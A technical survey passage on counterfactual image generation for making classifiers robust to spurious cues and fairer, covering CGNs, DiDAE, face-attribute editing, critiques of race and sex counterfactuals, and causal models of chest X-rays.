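In object recognition, the attribute a model should ignore is usually a spurious feature rather than a protected one. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can learn to predict "cow" from green pasture and may miss a cow on a beach. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) resamples such features with a generator that draws an object's shape, texture and background separately.

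### One image from three networks

Each of three neural networks receives a class label and some random noise. The shape network produces a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The texture network produces a picture f that the object's surface fills from edge to edge. The background network produces a scene b without the object. A fixed formula then combines the three:

$$x = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot b$$

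The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so a pixel takes its colour from f inside the mask and from b outside it.

During training, all three networks receive the same label and noise, and their combined picture has to resemble the one that BigGAN, an existing image generator, draws from that label and noise. This alone would not separate the three parts, because the texture network could draw the complete picture while the mask stayed at 1 everywhere. Each network therefore has its own loss as well:

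- Shape: the mask values must be close to 0 or 1, and the mask must cover between 10% and 90% of the image.
- Texture: a program cuts 36 small patches from the area where the mask is strongest and arranges them in a grid. The network learns to match this grid, which shows the object's surface but not its outline.
- Background: a pretrained detector looks for a prominent object, and training reduces what it finds until the object shrinks and disappears.

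Sauer and Geiger switched these losses off one at a time. On a standard measure of image quality, the pictures scored 198 without the texture loss and 196 without the background loss, close to BigGAN's 203, but a single network was drawing almost everything. With all the losses, the score was 130, but shape, texture and background were drawn separately. A developer who judged the generator by its realism would have chosen a version that didn't separate them.

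### An ostrich with the texture of a strawberry

After training, the program randomly picks a separate label for each network from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each class is equally likely, and a billion combinations are possible. If the program picks "ostrich" for the shape, "strawberry" for the texture and a diving scene for the background, the image shows an ostrich's outline covered in strawberry skin, under water. In Sauer and Geiger's illustration, an ordinary classifier labels this image a strawberry.

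Their own classifier has a shared body and three output layers, or heads. For this image, the correct answer is "ostrich" for the shape head, "strawberry" for the texture head and the diving class for the background head. Because the program drew the three labels independently, the shape head cannot use texture or background to predict its label. The other half of each training batch is real photographs, for which the classifier is trained to make the average of the three heads' outputs match the true label. That average is also the classifier's final answer.

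The program generates these images from random noise rather than by altering real photographs. But it can keep the noise fixed and resample only the labels, which gives several related images. On handwritten digits, classifiers trained on several images per noise sample performed better than those trained on one image per noise sample.

### Results on digits and photographs

Sauer and Geiger first added false cues to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit had its own colour. In a second, each digit also had its own background colour, and a third used textures instead of colours. In the test images the cues were random, so only the shape identified the digit. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

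| Training method | Digit colour | Digit and background colour | Digit and background texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Added images from an ordinary generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, best setting | 59.8% | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Features trained to hide the cue | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Added images with separate labels | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

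The ordinary generator hardly helped because it copies the correlation along with the digits. With separately drawn labels, colour matches shape in only one generated image in ten. If half the training set is real and colour always matches shape there, a rule based on colour is right for 55% of the images, while a rule based on shape is right for all of them. A larger share of generated images weakens the colour rule further, and test accuracy on the digits kept rising as Sauer and Geiger added more. On images like the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 100% to 97.4% with two colour cues and to 99.2% with textures.

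The effect on photographs was weaker. One test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A standard ImageNet classifier chose the class that matched the shape in 21% of cases, compared with 55% for the new shape head and 17% for the texture head. The combined classifier classified 74.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. An earlier method, which trains on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, raised the share of shape-based choices to 81%, but training only on repainted images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs to 60.2%.

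Another test pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The standard classifier was right for 86.2% of objects on a background typical of their class and 78.9% on a random one, a gap of 7.3 points. Training with the generated images reduced the gap to 3.3 points, with accuracies of 83.4% and 80.1%. Most of that reduction came from a 2.8-point drop in accuracy on typical backgrounds. A model that ignores the background should lose some accuracy there, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points.

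The generator also doesn't fully separate shape, texture and background. For a small bird high in the sky, the texture picture still contains a lot of sky. Sometimes part of the object, such as a dog's snout, remains in the background, though the new object usually covers it. The method assumes that each picture has one main object and a clear background. Sauer and Geiger note that this is not true of medical images.

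### Why correlated attributes are hard to separate

The three networks can produce a green zero even if every zero in the training data is red, because they are built on the assumption that colour and shape are separate. A general-purpose generator has to learn this separation from the data, which becomes harder as the data come closer to violating the overlap condition. If 955 of 1,000 sevens are red, the generator has only 45 examples of sevens in other colours.

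Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, propose a measure of the problem. For two attributes, such as digit and colour, they compare how one is distributed among images that happen to have a given value of the other with how it would be distributed if someone had set that value. If neither attribute causes the other, painting a digit red does not change which digit it is, so the second distribution is just the attribute's overall distribution. Adding the comparisons in both directions gives twice the mutual information:

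$$2\,I(Z_1;Z_2) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z_1,Z_2)}{p(Z_1)\,p(Z_2)}\right]$$

The measure is zero when the attributes are independent. In Reddy and colleagues' figures for coloured digits, it rises from 0.07 at a correlation of 0.1 to 1.24 at 0.5 and 4.04 at 0.95, much faster than in proportion to the correlation, as they describe it. With ten equally common digits and colours, the maximum is 2 ln 10, or about 4.6, when the colour fully determines the digit. They did not measure how the quality of generated images changes with this value. Their evidence that generation becomes harder is a set of images from a standard generator, which failed to separate the digit from its colour at a correlation of 0.95.

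Their method, CONIC, learns one change at a time while holding the other attribute fixed. To learn redness, it trains a network to turn non-red sevens into red ones. It then applies that network to other digits to produce red threes and red eights. A second network has to turn each result back into the original, which makes the reversibility test part of the training. Two more networks compare the images before and after the change, and add a penalty if the colour has stayed the same or the digit has changed. CONIC needs a label for every attribute it separates, whereas Sauer and Geiger's generator needs only class labels.

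On digits whose colour matched the label about 95% of the time, CONIC's images raised test accuracy from 46.4% to 65.6%. With two colour cues, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 92.4%, and with textures from 28.3% to 77.7%. Images from Sauer and Geiger's generator gave 42.2%, 47.5% and 43.8%, far below the results in the table above. However, thickness was an additional cue in these tests, because digits 0 to 4 were always thin in the training data and digits 5 to 9 always thick. The shape network draws a digit's outline and thickness together, so separate labels never produce a thick three. This may explain the difference.

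Reddy and colleagues also tried training on only the 5% of images that broke the correlation. This gave accuracies of 34.4%, 17.2% and 17.7%, lower than with all the images, because too few remained.

In the experiment on photographs, a classifier learned to recognise hair colour from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few men are blond. Adding 10,000 generated images of blond men to the training data increased accuracy on real blond men from 70.6% to 79.6%. But every test image showed a blond man, so a classifier that labelled everyone blond would have scored 100%. The result does not show whether the classifier stopped using sex as a clue or just predicted "blond" more often.

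### Marking the relevant region by hand

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object. The method treats everything outside them as irrelevant, so nobody has to list the false cues that area may contain.

They use the outlines to make two kinds of image. One keeps the object and its label but changes the background, for example by shuffling its pixels. The other removes the object and fills the gap. Such an image no longer shows its original class y, so training penalises whatever probability the model still gives to that class:

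$$-\log\big(1-P(y\mid x)\big)$$

The shape of the gap can reveal which object was removed, since a dog-shaped patch on a lawn still suggests a dog. Chang and colleagues therefore removed a whole rectangle around the object.

They tested both kinds on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. Their ordinary classifier was right for 82.0% of normal photographs, but for only 51.5% of objects on a random background from another class. Adding images with shuffled backgrounds raised both figures, to 83.5% and 57.1%. Adding images with the object removed and the gap filled by a generative network instead raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 53.3%, but lowered it on normal photographs to 80.5%. Adding both kinds raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 58.2%. The quality of the filling matters, because covering the gap with repeated tiles of background reduced accuracy on random backgrounds to 46.5%.

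Dividing an image into regions can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as an object's shape and its texture, or a person's hair colour and the sex that the whole face suggests.

### Finding a false cue that nobody has named

Sauer and Geiger chose their three factors in advance, Reddy and colleagues needed a label for each attribute, and Chang and colleagues needed a marked region. A developer who suspects a shortcut but does not know what it is can instead look for changes that make the classifier change its answer. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, build on a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

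1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Alter each training image so that the classifier gives a different answer.
3. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has, discard the altered image. If it has not, add the image to the training set with its old label.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which nearly all the people without blond hair are men. It correctly answers "not blond" for a dark-haired man. One edit lightens his hair, and the classifier correctly changes its answer to "blond", so the teacher discards the edit. Another edit gives him a woman's features but leaves his hair dark. If the classifier now answers "blond", it is using gender as a shortcut, and the edited image is added to the training set with the label "not blond".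 In this branch of research, a "counterfactual" is any edit that flips a classifier's answer, whether or not the edit follows a causal model.

Bender and Morik's generator, DiDAE, makes these edits with a formula. A pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, turns the photograph into a list of numbers z. A dictionary contains directions v_k in the space of such lists, ideally one for each visual feature. A simple approximation of the classifier gives the score w·z, whose sign determines the answer. To flip the answer by changing feature k alone, DiDAE computes

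$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}\,v_k$$

which changes the score from w·z to −w·z. A diffusion model then draws the new image from z′ and from a second code for details that z leaves out. In an extended version, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, instead move the feature to the most extreme value found in real images. Fixed step sizes had hardly changed some pictures and made others unrealistic.

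They tested this version on three benchmarks with very strong false cues. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness predicts the label in 98% of training cases. In the CelebA task, sex predicts blond hair in 98% of cases. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the hospital always predicts whether there is a tumour. The test sets are balanced so that the cue does not predict the label. The table shows the share of the original classifier's errors that retraining removed, for DiDAE and for SCE, a much slower generator that adjusts each image in many small steps.

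| Benchmark | Cue predicts the label in training | DiDAE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 77% | 91% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 98% | 36% | 23% |
| Camelyon17, tumours | 100% | 35% | 22% |

The DiDAE figure for tumours varied by about 10 points between runs, and the two SCE figures for real images come from single runs. In Bender and Morik's earlier experiments, retraining raised accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on Square, but only from 74.3% to 78.3% on CelebA. GroupDRO, which uses cue labels to give more weight to the groups with the most errors, reached 61.3% on Square and 73.0% on CelebA.

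These tests give the method more help than a developer who didn't know the cue would have. For CelebA, the researchers built the dictionary from labels for blond hair and sex, so they had in effect named the cue. The tumour dictionary used no such labels. But in all three tests the teacher was a classifier trained on unbiased data, and anyone who had that classifier could use it instead. The teacher matters most when the correlation is perfect, because the tumour and the hospital then predict the label equally well in the training data.

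A person can be the teacher, though this takes some effort. DiDAE groups its edits by direction, so the person can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. In single runs, this removed 80% of the errors on Square, about as many as judging every image. On CelebA it removed 21%, compared with 33% when every image was judged.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues came closer to the real problem with a public dictionary of 6,144 unlabelled directions. For each promising direction, they counted the edited images in which both the intended feature and the classifier's answer had changed. To check the method, they trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats using only fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The method ranked the water jet first. After a human teacher marked the false cues, retraining raised accuracy on boats without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%. But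 the search was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had used the same dictionary to select the training images.

They then examined a classifier for freight and passenger cars that they had trained on unfiltered photographs. The ranking pointed to rail tracks, a previously unreported shortcut. Retraining raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the original classifier had misjudged only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Many of the edits also replaced the whole scene with a view down an empty track, so the old label no longer fitted.

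### Drawing more of the rare combinations

Another way to deal with an unnamed cue is to look for rare kinds of image. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, group the images of each class into clusters by similarity, assuming that images with the same false cue will often land in the same cluster. They train an image generator that can produce images from any chosen cluster, then use it to generate more images for the small clusters. These images are new samples rather than edited versions of real ones.

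In the Waterbirds benchmark, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images, and only 56 of 4,795 show a waterbird on land. SAGE raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) from 73.2% to 89.5%. For recognizing blond hair in CelebA, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7%, but average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

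Adding the images to the training set accounts for little of this. On its own, it gave worst-group accuracies of 77.5% for the birds and 49.8% for CelebA. Retraining only the classifier's last layer on a generated set in which every kind of image was equally common contributed much more. Without any other generated images, this step gave 88.6% for the birds and 82.6% for CelebA.

SAGE forms its clusters within each class, so it can add examples only of combinations already in the data. In a third benchmark, MetaShift, cats appear in training only with sofas and beds, and dogs only with benches and bikes, so SAGE had no images of cats with benches to imitate. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 64.2% to 79.1%, perhaps because the generated images made each class more varied in other ways.

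## Faces edited to change gender, age or skin tone

Jaw, skin, brows and hairline all contribute to the gender that a face suggests, so developers often change such attributes by editing the code from which an image generator draws the whole face. A GAN trained on portraits turns a list of numbers z, for example 512 of them, into a picture G(z). All the possible lists together form the generator's latent space, and a developer can look for the direction in it that corresponds to an attribute:

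1. Generate several thousand faces from random codes, and have people or a classifier label each one for the attribute.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the code. Its weights w point straight across the boundary between faces with the attribute and faces without it.
3. Move a code along w and draw the picture again. Moving one way adds the attribute, and moving the other way removes it.

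### Adding glasses without adding a hat

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2021) uses this technique to balance training data. Its running example is a classifier that should recognise hats whether or not the person wears glasses. People often wear hats and sunglasses together outdoors, so a GAN trained on photographs also tends to draw them together. The direction that best separates faces with glasses from faces without them therefore points partly towards hats, so moving along it adds both.

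The correction uses a second direction. Let w_g be the direction for glasses and w_t the direction for hats, both of length 1. The glasses score, w_g·z + b_g, is positive for faces with glasses. The new code is

$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g\cdot z + b_g}{1-(w_g\cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g\cdot w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the glasses direction without its hat component, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The fraction sets the distance so that the glasses score changes sign but keeps its size.

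In a made-up two-dimensional latent space, let w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8) and b_g = 0. A face with neither hat nor glasses has the code (−1, −0.5), which scores −1 for both. Moving two units along w_g leads to (0.2, 1.1), which raises the glasses score to 1 but also raises the hat score to 0.2, so the face gains a hat. The corrected formula leads to (−1, 2), which raises the glasses score to 1 and keeps the hat score at −1. This move is 2.5 units long, and it would be longer if the two directions were more alike. With w_g·w_t = 0.95, it would be 6.4 units long, which could take the code into a region where the generator has learned little.

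In their main experiments, Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the perceived gender of faces. They generated 160,000 pairs of faces and gave both faces in a pair the label that an ordinary classifier assigned to the unedited one. They then added the pairs to 162,770 real photographs from CelebA and trained classifiers for attributes such as smiling and wearing a hat. For 14 attributes that annotators had labelled consistently, the share of cases the classifiers missed differed between the sexes by 13.9 percentage points on average, down from 16.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. When the gender of a generated face changed, the classifiers' scores changed by 0.06 on average, down from 0.09.

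The edited faces were essential. Adding only the unedited generated faces made the classifiers less fair than using no generated faces at all.

Some labels already depended on gender. Men labelled "young" in CelebA look older than women with the same label, so a single direction for "young" does not fit both. For attributes like this, using a separate target direction for each gender reduced the gap from 21.4 to 17.2 points on validation data.

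The method worked best when the correlation was weak or moderate. It left a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 7.0 for a rival method that trains a classifier for each gender and combines them. For strongly correlated attributes, the gap was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for the rival. One reason may be that these attributes require longer moves.

### Finding the direction without labels for gender

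In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use the entanglement to find which attribute is correlated with smiling. If most smiling faces in the training data are women's, a direction fitted to smiling also changes gender. The size of this change depends on the regularisation strength, a setting that controls how small the fit keeps its weights. The researchers fit the smile direction twice with very different settings, then subtract one direction from the other in proportions that cancel the smile. For example, if a step along one direction adds 1 unit of smile and 0.5 of femininity, and a step along the other adds 1 and 0.8, the difference contains 0.3 units of femininity and no smile. The developer can then see the correlated attribute in pictures edited along this difference.

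The researchers chose the proportions by trying 11 ratios on 100 photographs and using CLIP to check whether each edit had preserved the smile label. At the best ratio, the labels matched in 84.5% of cases. Some of the other 15.5% may be CLIP's mistakes, but some edits probably changed the expression too. So although the method needs no gender labels, it still needs a person or another model that can recognise a smile.

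During training, the program draws the strength of each edit at random. With n as the combined direction, it makes two versions of every face:

$$x' = G(z+\alpha' n),\qquad x'' = G(z-\alpha'' n),\qquad \alpha',\alpha''\sim \text{Uniform}(\alpha_l,\alpha_u)$$

An encoder learns to give both versions of a face the same representation, and a simple classifier learns to recognise smiles from it. Because the edits vary in strength, the encoder learns to ignore differences across a range of more masculine and more feminine appearances. Varying the strength gave better accuracy and fairness than keeping it fixed.

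The test used 20,000 CelebA faces, 90% of which were smiling women or unsmiling men. The method raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of sex and expression from 70.1% with ordinary training to 81.9%. It also reduced the equalised-odds gap, the largest difference between the sexes among faces with the same true label, from 25.3 to 7.4 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 88.2% and 88.4%. The method was less successful at reducing a youth classifier's reliance on sex, raising worst-group accuracy only from 42.0% to 51.3%.

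### When one attribute should change another

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat every side effect of an edit as an error. But Dash and colleagues use a causal graph in which age affects grey hair, so editing age should often change the hair too. Their full graph for age also includes a receding hairline and eyeglasses, and they estimate from the data how common each of these three attributes is among younger and older people.

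They used the generator to test a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label. Their measure of bias subtracts the changes for the worse from the changes for the better:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{unattractive}\to\text{attractive}) - P(\text{attractive}\to\text{unattractive})$$

They generated both versions of each face, as Kusner and colleagues did for the law students, so they compared each edited face with a reconstruction of the photograph rather than the photograph itself.

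Giving faces black hair and pale skin changed 18% of the classifier's labels, and 94% of those changes were from unattractive to attractive, a bias of about 0.16. Black hair alone produced a bias of only 0.02, so the classifier was responding mainly to the skin. Making faces older produced a bias of −0.136, and making them younger produced one of 0.087. Further training with the pair penalty cut the bias for black hair and pale skin from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

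Zero bias is a weaker condition than counterfactual fairness, although Dash and colleagues present the two as equivalent. In their results, brightening the pictures changed 19.2% of the labels, but the bias was −0.001 because the changes in the two directions cancelled out. The same could happen with a change of skin tone. They also tested the retrained classifier on pictures from the same generator that had produced its training pairs, so the test could not reveal errors in the edits.

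### A separate code for what two attributes share

Drawing a causal graph takes knowledge that a developer may not have. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, instead train an autoencoder to sort the information in a face into four codes. In their example, the label Y is smiling and the sensitive attribute S is gender:

- z_Y holds information about smiling.
- z_S holds information about gender.
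- z_R holds information relevant to both.
- z_X holds everything else.

One pair of classifiers predicts smiling from z_Y and z_R, and gender from z_S and z_R. Another pair tries to predict smiling from z_S alone and gender from z_Y alone, while the encoder learns to leave these two as uncertain as possible. The aim is to minimise

$$I(\hat Y;\hat S\mid z_R)$$

which is the information that the predictions of smiling and gender still give about each other once z_R is known. A further term in the training objective stops z_R from simply absorbing everything about both.

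A smile classifier trained on CAD-VAE's codes had an accuracy of 93.9% on CelebA and an equalised-odds gap of 0.021, compared with 91.8% and 0.034 for FADES, an earlier method that also models shared information. FairDisCo had a smaller difference between the sexes in the overall rate of "smiling" predictions (0.051, compared with 0.065 for CAD-VAE), but its accuracy was only 83.9%. On UTKFace, where the task was to tell whether someone was over 35, CAD-VAE's accuracy was 82.8% and its equalised-odds gap was 0.045.

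To change a person's gender, the program replaces z_S with the code from someone else's photograph. If it also replaces z_R, it adds make-up to women and moustaches to men. Ma and colleagues regard this as a natural adaptation that needs no expert knowledge. But the autoencoder learns only which features occur together, so its training cannot establish whether make-up is an effect of gender, and therefore belongs in the counterfactual, or is just common among the female celebrities in CelebA.

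### What else changes in an edited face

Many developers now edit photographs by typing an instruction. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six such editors on about a million images, giving each face a series of four instructions about hair, accessories or pose. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on average, ranging from about 14 for Nano Banana on CelebA to 68 for Flux-Dev on another set of celebrity faces. For example, a request for a bob cut often turned the hair straight or brown as well. All the editors made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men, and most also made more to older faces.

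A language model counted the changes and agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. It tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so the count leaves out changes to make-up and expression. Nair and colleagues did not ask for changes to race or gender.

Image editors can also change skin tone when the user didn't request it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62–71% of edited portraits, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Diffusion models can also exaggerate attributes that were supposed to stay fixed. If a developer edits a portrait of a Black woman to make her look older and her skin also becomes lighter, the original and edited portraits differ in two attributes. A developer who uses them to test a model may then mistake an effect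 of skin tone for an effect of age.

Editing only part of the picture solves some of this, but not all. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes race and gender in the face and keeps the rest of the photograph, though its instructions let hairstyle and accessories change where the new face requires it. This can put a man's face on a woman's body. The differences between genders remained when the researchers used only pictures where the new face's gender matched the body, so the mismatch was not the main cause.

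In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the unwanted changes and adjusted for them. They wanted to know why programs that classify gender make more errors on dark-skinned women. In the photographs of parliamentarians that had revealed the problem, almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so the effects of skin tone and hair length were hard to separate.

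They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They removed the components that the hair direction shared with the other attributes' directions, and the effect disappeared in their examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues later did much the same with hats and glasses.

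They still did not assume that the edits had worked. Five people rated every image for each of eight properties, including gender, skin tone, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. The researchers used these ratings as the truth, even where the generator had intended something else, and discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous. They then fitted a regression that predicts a classifier's errors from all the rated attributes together:

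$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each x_j records whether a face has an attribute, and β_j estimates that attribute's effect with the others held fixed. Suppose a classifier misjudges 20% of women with short hair and 10% of women with long hair, whatever their skin tone. If the edits left 60% of the dark-skinned women and 40% of the light-skinned women with short hair, the error rates would be 16% for dark-skinned women and 14% for light-skinned women. Comparing women with the same hair length removes that false difference.

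On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, but error rates were higher for women with shorter hair. A developer who relied on the parliamentarians' photographs might have collected more pictures of dark-skinned women, even though pictures of short-haired women would have helped more.

The adjustment works only for attributes that someone has rated, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found afterwards that earrings may also have mattered. It also fails if a rated attribute is an effect of the attribute being studied. For example, if beards are part of how gender affects a classifier, holding beards fixed hides some of gender's effect.

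### A model that treats individuals alike but groups differently

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used people's judgements to build test sets of real faces edited to change their sex. The researchers edited 720 photographs from the CelebA collection and 632 from LFW with a text-guided editor, then asked five annotators whether each edit was correct. The annotators looked at nine features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. The guidelines allowed make-up to change, because the editor tended to remove it when altering feminine features. A majority of the annotators approved only 230 of the CelebA edits and 144 of the LFW edits. Five other annotators checked these and judged that the sex had changed correctly in over 96% of them. Blond hair, grey hair and smiles were preserved in about 96% of cases for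 CelebA and 94% for LFW.

The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The table shows how often changing a person's sex or hair length altered the classifier's answer, and the equalised-odds gap between the sexes in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Answer changes with sex | Gap between the sexes | Answer changes with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
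| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Edited copies added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 | not reported |
| Penalty on pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| Distillation from the ordinary model | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

The penalty made the classifier treat individuals more consistently but widened the gap between the groups. Jung and colleagues attribute the wider gap to hair length, which is correlated with sex but, in their causal model, not caused by it. The edits leave hair length alone, so the penalty teaches the classifier to ignore jaws and brows but not long hair. Long hair still helps to predict the label in the training data, and the classifier relies on it more. To test this, they hand-painted rough strokes on 160 test pictures, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into longer hair or background. These changes altered the predictions of the classifier trained with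 the penalty more often than those of the ordinary one.

Anthis and Veitch proved that counterfactual and group fairness are equivalent when nothing else links the attribute to the input. That result does not apply here, because hair length is also linked to the attribute. For such cases, Jung and colleagues proved that if a classifier is counterfactually fair, the gap between the groups can't be larger than the effect that the linked feature, here hair length, could have on its answers.

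Their remedy, in the last row of the table, uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher. They average the teacher's internal representations of a face and its edited version, which cancels much of the influence of sex, and train a new classifier to match this average for both pictures. The ordinary classifier is a suitable teacher because it depends less on hair length than the one trained with the penalty. But adding edited copies to a method that reduces differences between groups is simpler and did about as well, with an accuracy of 93.8%, 3.9% of answers changing with sex, and a gap of 14.4 points.

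The annotators had not filtered the training edits. If these edits were no better than the test edits, most would have failed the filter, so mistakes in the edits may also have contributed to the results.

### Can anyone change only a person's race or sex?

Jung and colleagues' explanation depends on treating hair length as separate from sex. Some critics deny that a person can be divided in this way. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that race cannot change while everything else about a person stays the same, because a racial category is made up of social meanings and relations, such as how institutions treat people and what others expect of them. The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy disguises himself as a white man. Editing a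 photograph similarly changes how a person looks but not the person's position in society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to another feature implies that sex comes first and the feature follows. They object that many such features are part of what makes sex a social category, so no one can set sex to a new value and then work out its effects on them. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that a claim about what would have happened to someone of another race or sex needs a coherent account of what those categories are. They doubt that social categories can usually be manipulated as the method requires.

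Editing a photograph of a woman to show her as a man requires deciding whether he would wear make-up, have long hair or smile for the camera. CAD-VAE can add or leave out the make-up, and Jung and colleagues keep the hair. Each choice produces a different "counterfactual", and the photograph doesn't determine which is right.

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. Their generated faces belong to nobody, so there is no identity or social position to change. They use "gender" to mean what a casual observer would report, just as people see Michelangelo's *David* as male although it is marble. A face classifier receives only pixels, and an experiment can settle whether certain visible features affect its output.

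Dash and colleagues chose not to edit CelebA's "male" attribute, because a causal graph for it would have had to include social conventions that change. They criticise an earlier graph in which gender affected smiling and narrow eyes. They were willing to edit age because people broadly agree on some of its visible effects. Jung and colleagues instead list the features they count as sex, and concede that a two-valued label can't fully represent them.

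These replies justify using edited faces to test or train a classifier's response to appearance. They do not show that a system ignores race or sex in the critics' wider sense. A hiring program could give the same score to both versions of an edited face and still mark applicants down for a hairstyle or career break that is more common among women. After training with the penalty, the blond-hair classifier responded less to the facial features on Jung and colleagues' list but more to hair length. Anyone who counts long hair as part of being seen as a woman could conclude that the training made the classifier more sensitive to gender in that respect.

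## Chest X-rays: changing one attribute without changing the others

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* that neural networks, unlike doctors, can recognise a patient's race from a medical image. A network that detects disease may therefore use race, sex or age as a shortcut.

People can reject a bad edit of a face by looking at it, but to check an edited X-ray, researchers mostly rely on classifiers that predict each attribute from the image. According to *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (2025), such classifiers are among the most practical ways to check whether the intended attribute changed and whether others did.

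### An autoencoder with a causal graph

In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a deep structural causal model of chest X-rays, meaning one whose equations are neural networks. They trained it on MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset, using each patient's age, sex, race and whether the patient had pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They assumed a causal graph in which all four attributes affect the image and age also affects effusion. Making a patient older can therefore add an effusion, but changing the patient's sex or race should not change whether they have one.

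The equation for the image is a hierarchical variational autoencoder. It works like the autoencoders for law students, but its code has many layers, which the decoder uses one after another to build up the picture. It computes a counterfactual as follows:

1. Abduction: the encoder infers the code z from the X-ray x and its attributes. From z and the attributes, the decoder predicts a brightness μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. The remaining noise is ε = (x − μ)/σ.
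2. Action: the developer changes an attribute, and the model recomputes any attribute that depends on it.
3. Prediction: the decoder runs again with the same z and the new attributes, which gives new values μ̃ and σ̃. The counterfactual is x̃ = μ̃ + σ̃ε.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then ε = 0.5. If changing the patient's sex lowers the prediction to 0.50 and leaves the standard deviation the same, the new brightness is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52.

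After ordinary training, the decoder often ignored the new attributes, because it had not learned to separate their effect from that of the code. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues corrected this form of leakage with a second round of training. They first trained a predictor for each attribute on real X-rays. Then they gave patients randomly drawn attributes, generated the counterfactuals, and adjusted the autoencoder so that the predictors would output the new values. A constraint kept the autoencoder from getting worse at modelling real images.

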